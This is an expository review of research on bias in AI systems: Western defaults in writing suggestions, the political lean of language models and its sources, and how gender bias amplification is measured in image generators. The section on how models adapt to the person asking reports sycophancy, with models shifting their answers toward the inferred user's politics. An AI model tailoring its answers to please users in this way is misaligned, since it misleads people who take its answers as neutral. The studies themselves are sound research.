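The audit shows that a model built in China can still have occupational stereotypes. It is weaker evidence that the stereotypes are specifically Chinese, because many jobs have a similar gender balance in China and the West, and the audit included no Western model. A better test would use occupations that are mostly female in one country and mostly male in another. The census also dates from 2010, so some of the apparent exaggeration could reflect later changes in the workforce.

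### How suggestions change what people write

A cultural default can affect people's own writing when software offers to finish their sentences. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. They randomly assigned participants to write alone or with short suggestions from GPT-4o. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. In a preliminary check, it gave Western suggestions even without the instruction "Give American suggestions". It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer's text included Indian context.

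The suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike, raising the average similarity between them from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers also compared writers who had help with writers from the other country who had none, and found that suggestions brought Indians closer to Americans' unaided style more than the reverse. Both effects were small, and the statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent although they came from only 118 people.

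A second test used a simple program trained to tell whether a writer came from India or the United States. For the emails, which rarely mention Indian or American things, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60.0% with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time with suggestions. Better grammar does not explain the drop, because suggestions reduced writers' errors by similar amounts in both countries.

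The essays show that cultural detail can get lost when people write with suggestions. One Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another accepted suggested phrases about family gatherings and joyous celebrations. The evidence that suggestions changed people's choice of subject is much weaker. Three Indians named sushi as their favourite food with suggestions and none did without, but the share who wrote about Christmas rose only from 12.5% to 13.9%.

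Indians also benefited less from each suggestion. Suggestions helped both groups finish faster, with no significant difference in the time saved, but they made up 53% of the Indians' text compared with 42% of the Americans'. The Indians also changed or deleted suggestions in slightly more of their essays.

### "A wedding" in Lagos

Suppose a user in Lagos, Nigeria, asks an image model only for "a wedding" and gets a picture of a bride in a white dress beside a tiered cake. The problem is that the model would probably produce the same picture wherever the user lived, and users would have to specify any other kind of wedding. The picture is not necessarily wrong for Lagos, since many Nigerian couples have a church wedding as well as a traditional ceremony.

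One answer is to use the customs of the user's country. This would often be closer to what the person wants, and the survey results suggest that recent models can adapt when they know the country. But location doesn't always show which customs the user wants, since the user may be a foreigner, or a novelist writing about Lisbon. Customs also vary within a country. In Nigeria, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa weddings differ, as do Christian and Muslim ones. A model that simply added "Nigerian" to the prompt could produce an outsider's outdated idea of Nigeria.

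Another answer is to show a mix of the world's cultures. That would suit a publisher who needs 40 pictures for a schoolbook better than someone who wants only one. Nigeria has about 3% of the world's people, so a random draw by population would show the user in Lagos a wedding from another country about 97% of the time. Someone would also have to decide whether to weight the mix by population or give every culture an equal share, and that choice depends on general standards for representing groups.

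Asking the user first avoids guessing and works well in a chatbot, especially if the user is about to print 200 invitations. But it is a nuisance when someone wants a quick sketch, and software that completes sentences as people type can hardly stop to ask. Asking can also be unfair if the system questions users in Lagos but immediately gives users in Ohio the wedding they expected. People outside the default culture then still do extra work, as the Indian writers did when they had to type more before the suggestions fitted.

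For a single picture, the user's country is probably the best of these, as a first guess that is easy to change. The system could offer several wedding pictures that people in Lagos would recognise, including one with a white dress, and state which location it assumed. It should ask first only when a wrong guess would cause serious problems, and it should follow the same rule for users in Ohio.

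## Political bias and the slant users perceive

Few people who ask a chatbot about the minimum wage state which party's view the answer should favour, so the model needs a political default. The right default is hard to choose. The midpoint between the two main American parties is not the midpoint of politics in Finland, and on a question of fact the correct answer may not lie between the parties. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that the Trump administration pushed for AI "free from ideological bias" without giving guidance on how to define or measure such bias.

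Researchers use the term political bias for three different things:

- The opinions a model gives on a questionnaire, such as whether it agrees that the rich should pay more tax.
- Uneven treatment of the two sides in ordinary use. In an early test that Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, ChatGPT tended to write positive limericks about liberal politicians and negative ones about conservatives.
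- Perceived slant, which is the political lean that readers see in an answer.

A model can have one of these without the others. It could choose the left-wing option for every question on a questionnaire and still write equally persuasive speeches for both parties. Readers could also see a slant in an answer that treats both sides evenly, perhaps because the evidence on that question favours one of them.

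### Political content in open training data

Questionnaires have produced the most consistent results. Neuman and colleagues found a dozen papers from 2022 to 2025 reporting that language models lean left, and none reporting the opposite. One common explanation is that the training data lean left too. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined this explanation in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), using three families of open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) whose training data are public and barely overlap.

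They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
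| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Most of the text has no clear political lean, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. When tested on news articles that people had already labelled, the language model used for sorting identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. The researchers also counted news articles by the known lean of the outlet, without using a language model, and found more from left-leaning outlets in three of the pretraining datasets.

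They then measured support for eight policies, such as a larger welfare state and tighter limits on migration:

stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

If 300 documents favour a policy and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. To score the models, the researchers took 239 statements from European voting guides, prepared 72 versions of each, and collected 30 responses to every version. The models' scores correlated with those of their training data at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the correlation was above 0.9 before post-training and rose only slightly afterwards.

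This is good evidence that the data and the models lean the same way, but weaker evidence that each model learned its lean from its own data. Each correlation is based on only eight policies, some left-wing and others right-wing, so any two left-leaning sources will tend to support and oppose the same ones. The four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own.

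### What fine-tuning adds

Post-training could strengthen a lean the model already has. Neuman and colleagues tested this by giving twelve scales, mostly from political science, to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version was more liberal on seven scales, more conservative on four and unchanged on one. The average shift was 11% of a scale's length towards the liberal end.

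Most of that shift comes from one sexism scale, where the score moved by 95%. Without it, the average shift would be about 3%. The base model strongly agreed with every statement on that scale, including one that women seek power by controlling men, while the fine-tuned version rejected them all. Base models are poor at following instructions, so its identical answers may not reflect any consistent view. On a Pew Research Center scale, both versions got the most liberal score possible.

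Neuman and colleagues asked seven chatbots to estimate how much fine-tuning had changed their answers, and the average estimate was also 11%. The match is probably a coincidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, models have no record of how each stage of training changed them.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found almost no change in a second pair of models, a Qwen model before and after post-training. The study put models into 20 role-played disputes, on subjects such as forming a union at work, and three language models scored the values in each response from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The Qwen model scored 25.7 before post-training and 26.1 after it. Seven of the eight models tested leaned left, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. But the scoring models gave a deliberately balanced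 response 15.5, so part of the apparent lean probably comes from them.

These comparisons and the one for OLMo 3 suggest that models usually lean left by the end of pretraining. The effect of post-training seems to vary with the model and the test.

### State media in the training data

Adding documents to a model's training can provide evidence of causation, not just correlation. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, did this with Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government scripts or curates. They first searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for five-word sequences that matched such media. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

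The researchers then further pretrained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. This is direct evidence that training text can change the political slant of a model's answers. However, articles added at the end of training may have more influence than the same articles scattered through a much larger collection.

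The researchers could not do this with commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in different languages. In a blinded comparison of answers about China's leaders and institutions, nine people judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable than the answer to the English one in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models asked in a country's own language also favoured its government more where the press was less free. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the audits with newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

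Comparing one model's answers across languages rules out many differences between companies. This matters because Chinese developers must also obey the state's content restrictions, which *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes from bias that models inherit from society. A company could still moderate its model differently in each language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes the related point that a model's region of origin affects both its training data and its moderation. Writing in Good Authority, a political science publication, the state-media researchers accept that none of their studies proves the claim on its own. The extra pretraining shows that the mechanism works, and the language comparisons show the pattern it would produce.

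Languages with little web text may be the most exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data.

### What American readers see

A questionnaire score doesn't show whether readers would notice a lean in an ordinary answer. In an experiment summarised in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked about the answers' political slant. The respondents made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

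According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, survey respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. They judged nearly all the models' responses to be left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, and saw one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 topics. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

Republicans and many Democrats judged the answers left-leaning, and independents also saw slant on many topics. Respondents' own politics don't seem to explain why both parties saw a left lean, because a centrist answer that looks left-wing to a Republican should look right-wing to a Democrat.

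The ratings can't show where the slant came from. Google and OpenAI probably trained their models on much of the same web text, and the open pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined were politically very similar. The difference between the two companies' models is therefore a reason to suspect post-training or the companies' instructions.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested instructing the models to be neutral. The models then expressed more ambivalence, and readers saw less left-wing slant in the answers. This change was particularly clear among Republicans, who also reported modestly more interest in using the models. A short instruction can therefore reduce perceived slant without changing the training data. It doesn't necessarily improve the answers, because a model can become more ambivalent by leaving out a conclusion that the evidence supports.

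### Accurate answers that look slanted

If someone asks a model whether human activity is warming the planet, the accurate answer is yes, a view more common among Democrats than Republicans. A reader might therefore see the answer as slanted, and asking the model to be neutral could remove that impression only by making the answer less accurate. Ratings of perceived slant don't distinguish this case from one in which the model takes sides on a question of values.

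Westwood, Grimmer and Hall do not think their results are explained by accurate answers looking slanted. Their reasons are that most of their topics involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle, and that respondents from both parties saw a slant. The first reason is stronger. Both parties could see a slant in an accurate answer, because a Democrat can recognise that an accurate answer about the climate suits the Democrats and call it left-leaning without thinking anything is wrong with it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also caution that perceived slant is only one of several criteria that companies and policymakers may want to use.

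Neuman and colleagues object to calling a political lean a bias at all. They argue that holding a position is different from being prejudiced against people who disagree, and that the models' emphasis on care and fairness is not an error to correct. This defence is reasonable for a commentator whose politics are known, but it works less well for a chatbot that many people use as a neutral source, since they may not realise that an answer takes a side.

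Checking the same answers for both accuracy and slant would help separate these cases. Experts could look for factual errors and missing arguments while readers rated the political lean. If an answer about the climate was accurate and complete but readers still rated it left-wing, the developer might do better to explain the evidence than to soften the conclusion. If an answer about abortion left out the strongest argument on one side, the developer would have good reason to change it.

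### How models adapt to the person asking

The people who rated those answers had not asked the questions themselves. In ordinary use, a model may have or infer information about the user and adjust its answer, which is called sycophancy when the answer shifts toward the user's views. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested how much this affects questionnaire results.

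In April 2026, researchers tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a 25-question Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. The experiment produced 30,990 responses. When the prompt included no information about the user, all six models leaned left on all three tests.

For the survey questions, Törnberg and Schimmel checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one set into the other. For example, a model might always choose the first of four ordered options. If 60% of Democrats choose the first option and 40% the second, the model's distance from Democrats is 0.4 steps. If Republicans divide evenly between the third and fourth,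 its distance from them is 2.5 steps, so the model is closer to Democrats.

They then took the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most and added a sentence about the person asking, such as one that began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view".

| Person asking | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
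| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the Democratic introduction raised it by 10 to 17 points. Measured by average distance, the models moved eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. Part of this difference could be because models that are already close to Democrats have less room to move closer.

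Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume an academic is asking and partly adapt their answers to that person. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic in 94% of responses. In another test, the models had to predict which answer the asker wanted to each of the 30 most divisive questions. They chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the prompt gave no identity, 87% when it identified the asker as a progressive Democrat, and 19% when it identified the asker as a conservative Republican.

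The experiment shows that a model's questionnaire score can change with who is asking. It explains less convincingly why the models lean left by default. The answers barely changed when the person asking was a student doing homework, an "ordinary American" or a retiree. The largest shift away from Democrats' answers among these three was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican on the same questions. If the models lean left mainly to please academics, a retiree should have received noticeably different answers.

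The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because the models that leaned furthest left by default also shifted furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. That argument is weak, because models that started further left would also have shifted further if all six had followed an instruction and ended up in roughly the same place.

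Each model had the same training data whoever was asking, so the data alone can't explain why its answers changed. The data could still explain its default lean. The changes may come partly from post-training, because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

### Chatbots before the 2026 midterm elections

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* published a test of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya, which comes from the social network Gab. They handled political questions very differently, according to Vivek (2026) in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. In *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, Wulfsohn (2026) reports for Fox News that ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time and that Claude and Grok also leaned left to varying degrees.

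The result for Grok differs from that in *PoliticsBench*, where its average score was slightly to the right but its scores varied widely between scenarios. Different questions or model versions could explain the difference. The figure for ChatGPT also depends on the choice of questions, and it measures how often answers leaned left, not how far. Like other tests of finished chatbots, this one can't show where a lean came from.

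In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), researchers at Princeton audited the answers that 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine received in their own accounts from 31 October to 3 November. A browser extension sent questions about the Senate candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on, so that the answer could draw on earlier conversations, and twice with memory off.

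Asking twice in each setting let the researchers subtract ChatGPT's ordinary variation from the difference that memory made:

effect of memory = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

Two language models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which setting had produced it. AI judges can have their own political lean. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classify neutral news articles as left-leaning. A constant lean in the judges would largely cancel out in the Princeton audit, because the researchers compared answers given to the same user, but it would distort an estimate of how far ChatGPT leans overall.

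Memory increased the gap in slant by 0.12 standard deviations, about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. These results are preliminary, and the project warns that the figures may change.

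The average shift is tiny compared with the one Törnberg and Schimmel found. Their prompts stated the user's party and asked for the model's opinion in a multiple-choice format, while the Princeton questions mostly asked for information and relied on whatever ChatGPT's memory held about the user. The audit may also miss some personalisation, because models often have access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. It provides no evidence about political bias in the training data, which were the same whether memory was on or off.

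An answer that shifts towards the user's party can become more or less balanced. With ChatGPT's memory turned on, the rating of its voting advice to a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs went from −1.5 (leaning Democratic) to 0 (balanced). For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 to −3, and ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate.

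## What bias amplification means and how it is measured

Researchers can tell bias amplification from inherited bias only by counting the same thing in the training data and in the output. The result depends heavily on which training examples they count. Many studies that report amplification compare the output with the workforce and never examine the training data.

### The formula

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, by Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, measures bias as the distance from an equal split between women and men. For each occupation:

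amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training images. The vertical bars mean only the size of the difference counts. In the engineer example, the output (10% women) is 40 points from an equal split and the training data (25% women) are 25 points from it, so the model amplified the bias by 15 points. For an occupation that leans female, a rise from 80% to 90% women is also amplification, by 10 points. A negative result means the model reduced the bias.

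The formula works only if the training data and the output lean toward the same gender. If women were 40% of an occupation in the training images and 60% in the output, both would be 10 points from an equal split and the result would be zero, despite a shift of 20 points. Seshadri and colleagues therefore exclude such cases. For five occupations (assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor), the output leaned the opposite way from the training data with every prompt they tried, and the researchers could not explain why.

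An average across occupations can also hide a shift. Suppose a model lowers the share of women by 10 percentage points in each of two occupations. In one, the share falls from 30% to 20%, which counts as 10 points of amplification. In the other, it falls from 70% to 60%, which counts as a reduction of 10 points. The average is zero, even though the model shows fewer women in both occupations.

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, instead defines amplification as a shift away from the proportions in the training data. Taken literally, that would include a model raising the share of female engineers from 25% to 40%, which is a reduction in bias under the formula.

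### From labelling pictures to generating them

The formula adapts a measure from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied systems that label photographs. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but the trained system labelled only 16% of the cooks in new photographs as men, so the lean towards women grew by 17 percentage points. The average amplification was 5 points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already made up more than 70% of the people.

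*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found several problems with this measure, including its use of 50% as the neutral point. A second collection of photographs that Zhao and colleagues used had about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of the photographs with ovens, so the measure treated ovens as biased towards men. But that is well below men's share of the whole collection, so ovens were associated with women. When the trained system strengthened that association, the measure recorded a reduction in bias. This problem should matter less for Stable Diffusion. In LAION-400M, a collection similar to its training data, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* labelled about 42% of the people as men and 35% as women.

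The measure also conflates two kinds of error. A system might wrongly predict a keyboard because a photograph shows a man, or wrongly predict a man because it shows a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky's directional version scores these separately. Men's share of the photographs with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions, and the directional analysis traced the rise to the system predicting "man" too often when a keyboard was present. In photographs of men, the system predicted too few keyboards. A prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" tests only the direction from occupation to gender. To test the other direction, a researcher could request "a woman at work" and count how often each job appears.

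The measured amplification also depended on the system's cut-off for choosing "man". The system labelled 75.6% of the people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky changed the cut-off so that the system predicted men at the rate found in the data, the average amplification fell from 4.0 to 0.1 points. Image generators have comparable settings, for guidance and sampling, which can increase a bias.

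Each photograph has a correct label, so a system that labels photographs without mistakes does not amplify bias. For an image generator, a request for "a photo of an engineer" has no correct gender, so researchers can only compare the generated pictures with a set of training images, and they have to decide which images belong in that set.

### Stable Diffusion and its training captions

Seshadri and colleagues showed how much this decision matters by comparing Stable Diffusion's pictures with LAION, its training data. They wrote four prompts for each of 62 occupations, including mechanic, journalist and receptionist: "A photo of the face of" the worker, "A portrait photo of" the worker, and photos of the worker "smiling" and "at work". They generated 500 pictures for each prompt, or 124,000 for each version of the model. A program labelled the gender of each face. In a check of 200 training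 and generated images, its labels matched the majority view of seven people 98% of the time.

For the training data, they began with 500 random images per occupation whose captions mentioned it. They then made the captions and prompts progressively more alike. These are the averages for version 1.4 of the model:

| Training images used | Prompts used | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | The four short prompts | 12.57 points |
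| The same captions, minus those with gender words | The four short prompts | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | The four short prompts | 6.76 points |
| Most similar captions, minus those with gender words | The four short prompts | 4.35 points |
| Random captions that mention the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |
| The same captions, minus those with gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 points |

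In the first four rows, the generated pictures are the same. Only the training images change, yet the measured amplification falls by almost two-thirds.

Much of the first drop comes from how people write captions. On average, 59.5% of the captions specified gender, and people seem to mention it more often when it is unexpected. Captions specified the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Suppose the training data contain 25 female and 75 male mechanics. Removing the captions with gender words would leave 8 women and about 52 men, so women would make up 13% of the remaining images. These remaining images are the most relevant to the prompt "a mechanic", which doesn't specify gender either. In the paper's engineer example, women are 40% of the images whose captions contain gender words and 10% of those whose captions don't. The model's output is also 10% women, so the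 15 points of amplification disappear when it is compared with the second group.

Captions and prompts also differ in other ways. Captions that mentioned a "president" included the heads of a business association and of a basketball team's operations, while the prompt produced images of national leaders, often American ones. Captions also tend to describe clothes, activities and places, which can hint at gender. To reduce these differences, Seshadri and colleagues used a program that scores sentence similarity to select the 500 captions closest to each prompt. This lowered the average to 6.76 points, or 4.35 when they also removed captions with gender words.

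Finally, they used the training captions as prompts and generated ten pictures from each. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, but this figure understates how much the model amplifies bias, because more than half of the captions contained gender words, as in "female mechanic". For those captions, the generated gender matched the training image 98.4% of the time, so these prompts tested little more than whether the model follows instructions. For the other captions, where the model had to fill in the gender, amplification was 2.05 points, three times the overall figure but still far below 12.57.

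### Whether the model amplifies bias after all

These results suggest that most, but not all, of the amplification first measured came from comparing prompts with captions of a different kind. With the captions that most closely matched the short prompts, amplification still averaged 4.35 points, ranging from 1.11 for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". It was statistically significant for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts but not for the other two, though that doesn't show it was zero for those two.

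Matching captions to prompts could also hide some amplification. If the program that scores similarity has a gender bias, it might rate captions about male engineers as closer to the prompt. The selected training images would then show too many men, and the model would seem to amplify less than it does. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the program can reinforce some biases. They also point out that Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to interpret prompts. CLIP's training data are not public, so the comparison can't separate the bias CLIP contributes from the rest.

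*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* finds that a linear prediction accounts for 60–70% of gender bias, but this doesn't show whether models amplify bias either. If a model doubled every occupation's distance from an equal gender split, a straight line would still predict its bias perfectly, but with a steeper slope. The study lists amplification as one possible source of the bias that its prediction leaves unexplained.

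The choice of which training images to compare the model's output with makes no difference to what users see. Someone who asks the model in the example for "a photo of an engineer" gets a picture of a woman one time in ten, although women are a quarter of the engineers in the training images. That exaggeration is real even if it comes from the way people write captions. The cause matters more to developers, because it affects which remedy will work. In the mechanic example, deleting gender words from the captions would raise women's share of the images captioned simply "mechanic" from 13% to 25% without adding any pictures. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts. Developers would probably need to keep some captions with gender words, or the model might get worse at producing a female mechanic on request.

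How often this affects people depends on how often they leave gender out. Prompt length is a poor guide to that, since someone can write 30 words about an engineer's surroundings, the lighting and the camera without mentioning gender. Many real prompts are longer than those in the experiment, though measurements from the logs of early image generators differ. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of 1.8 million prompts written for Stable Diffusion, found that lengths of around 6 to 12 tokens were the most common. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) found a median of 26 terms in the same collection and 20 for another generator, Midjourney. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) found that users describing men and women most commonly wrote 20 to 50 words.

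*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested two newer commercial models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, with prompts that don't specify gender or skin tone, such as "a person" and "someone". Both models showed strong and consistent skews in gender and skin tone. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this is amplification, because they don't have access to the training data.

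### The same problem with text

Researchers can also compare training data with output for open language models. *How far can bias go?* (2024) examined OLMo 7B and Dolma, the text it was pretrained on. The base model's output reflected the gender balance of the data most clearly in a few sectors, including construction, where women were under-represented. Fine-tuning made the model's portrayal of women more balanced. The fine-tuning examples still leaned male, by 61% to 39%, but less than Dolma did.

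In the newer OLMo 3, the text used for the first stage of fine-tuning had only 7.7% more female words than male ones. Gadhia considers this difference too small to explain why post-training made the model write about women more often. The effect could be amplification, but the comparison may have the same problem as the one with random captions, because the word count covers many kinds of text, while the test asked for stories about people with a stated occupation and no stated gender. A closer comparison would use only training examples that introduce someone by occupation and then reveal their gender.

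### Audits that use labour statistics

Companies rarely publish the training data of commercial models, so most audits compare their pictures with the workforce. The difference they measure has two parts:

output − workforce = (output − training data) + (training data − workforce)

In the engineer example with a workforce that is 20% female, this gives −10 = −15 + 5. The audit would understate the amplification because the data had more women than the workforce did. An audit can also overstate amplification. If women were 48% of scientists but only 15% of the scientists in the training images, a model that copied its data perfectly would be 33 points below the workforce without amplifying anything. An audit that uses labour statistics is useful for measuring how far the data and the model together exaggerate imbalances in the workforce, but it doesn't show how much the model added.

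Contreras used this approach to test 13 commercial image models with 75 prompts, one for each profession. The amplification score is a relative percentage:

score = (model's distance from 50% / workforce's distance from 50% − 1) × 100

Contreras calculated it separately for stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions and averaged the two. These are five of the models, compared with American labour statistics:

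| | Men in male professions | Men in female professions | Men in other professions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American workforce | 81.1% | 17.0% | 49.8% | – |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96.0% | 4.0% | 40.0% | +43.8% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% | +25.6% |
| Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | 88.0% | 24.0% | 60.0% | +0.6% |
| Titan Image Generator v2 (Amazon) | 75.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% | −14.3% |
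| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64.0% | 37.5% | 44.0% | −58.5% |

The scores range from Gen-4's +43.8% to Nova Canvas's −58.5%, and both Amazon models made the stereotypes weaker than they are in the workforce. The scores are percentages, not percentage points, so Gen-4's +43.8% means its pictures were only about 13 to 15 percentage points more stereotyped than the workforce.

A model can also score low without matching the workforce. Imagen 4 Fast scored almost zero, but in both male and female professions its share of men was about 7 percentage points too high. This counted as amplification in male professions and as a reduction in female ones, so the two cancelled out. The score also leaves out professions without a strong stereotype, where GPT Image 1 showed men 88% of the time. Gen-4 had the highest score but was among the most balanced models overall, with men in 46.7% of its pictures, because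 the many men it showed in male professions offset the many women it showed in female ones.

The results for individual models are also uncertain, because each percentage comes from 25 pictures or fewer. Contreras suggests that Nova Canvas's results reflect the developer's choices, most likely rewritten prompts or filtered outputs. If so, the audit measured the whole product, and the underlying model might still amplify the bias in its training data.

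In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown subtract women's share of the workforce from their share of the pictures and call the result an "amplification gap". They also report each version's average distance from an equal split.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Gap, all 20 occupations | Gap, 10 historically female occupations | Distance from equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −27.1 points | −41.1 points | 28.9 points |
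| 2.1 | −27.6 points | −39.8 points | 31.5 points |
| SDXL | −31.2 points | −45.9 points | 32.5 points |
| 3 Medium | −20.4 points | −26.0 points | 29.1 points |

SDXL, an intermediate version, was worst on every measure. Whether the newest version, 3 Medium, improved on the oldest, 1.5, depends on the baseline. It was almost 7 points closer to the makeup of the workforce, but no closer to an equal split.

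The gap is better described as a lean towards men than as amplification. Women are 92% of American hair stylists but only 31% of those in SDXL's pictures, and this gap of −61 points is one of the largest in the study. This is a serious misrepresentation, but it reverses the stereotype that hair stylists are women rather than exaggerating it, so Seshadri and colleagues' rule would exclude the occupation.

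*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) separates the two effects by checking whether each occupation's majority gender has a larger or smaller share in the generated images than in the American workforce. The models tended to show a higher share of men than the workforce has, but they also exaggerated the female majority in many occupations. In the Flux models, female majorities grew more often than they shrank.

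Even a close match between a model's pictures and the workforce is weak evidence about whether the model amplifies bias in its training data. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared pictures from two image models with Finnish occupational statistics. In gender-balanced occupations, women appeared in 48.4% of Ideogram's pictures but 3.2% of DALL·E 3's. Ideogram's share of women was within the real range for all five groups of occupations, from those with under 10% women to those with over 90%. Ideogram may have copied balanced training data accurately, or its developer may have corrected a bias that would otherwise have appeared.

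### An amplification claim without a baseline for the data

Some studies report amplification without using training data or labour statistics. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Turin gave GPT-5 the text of 114 job advertisements from LinkedIn in Italy (*Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, 2026). They asked it to describe the ideal candidate for each job and to choose "female" or "male". It chose "male" for 81 candidates (71%) and "female" for 33 (29%). All the candidates for human resources jobs were women, and all those for operations, technical and manufacturing jobs were men.

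Ullasci and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, generative models amplify the gender biases of their training data. Their statistical test compared the overall result with an equal split, so it shows that GPT-5 favoured men but not that it amplified a bias in its training data. The output was 71% men, 21 points above an equal split. If men made up 60% of the people in comparable training text, the model amplified the bias by 11 points, but if they made up 80%, it reduced the bias by 9 points. The researchers also suggest that the model picked up and strengthened biased language in the advertisements, but they didn't measure the bias in the advertisements.

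The results for separate job groups are more suggestive of amplification. The human resources group was 100% female in GPT-5's output, and it is hard to believe that every human resources worker in its training text was a woman, so some amplification in that group is likely. But the prompt required a single answer each time, and a model that always chose the likelier gender would turn even a modest majority in its data into 100%. Researchers could check this properly by repeating the experiment with an open model and counting the women and men in training passages that describe candidates for the same jobs.

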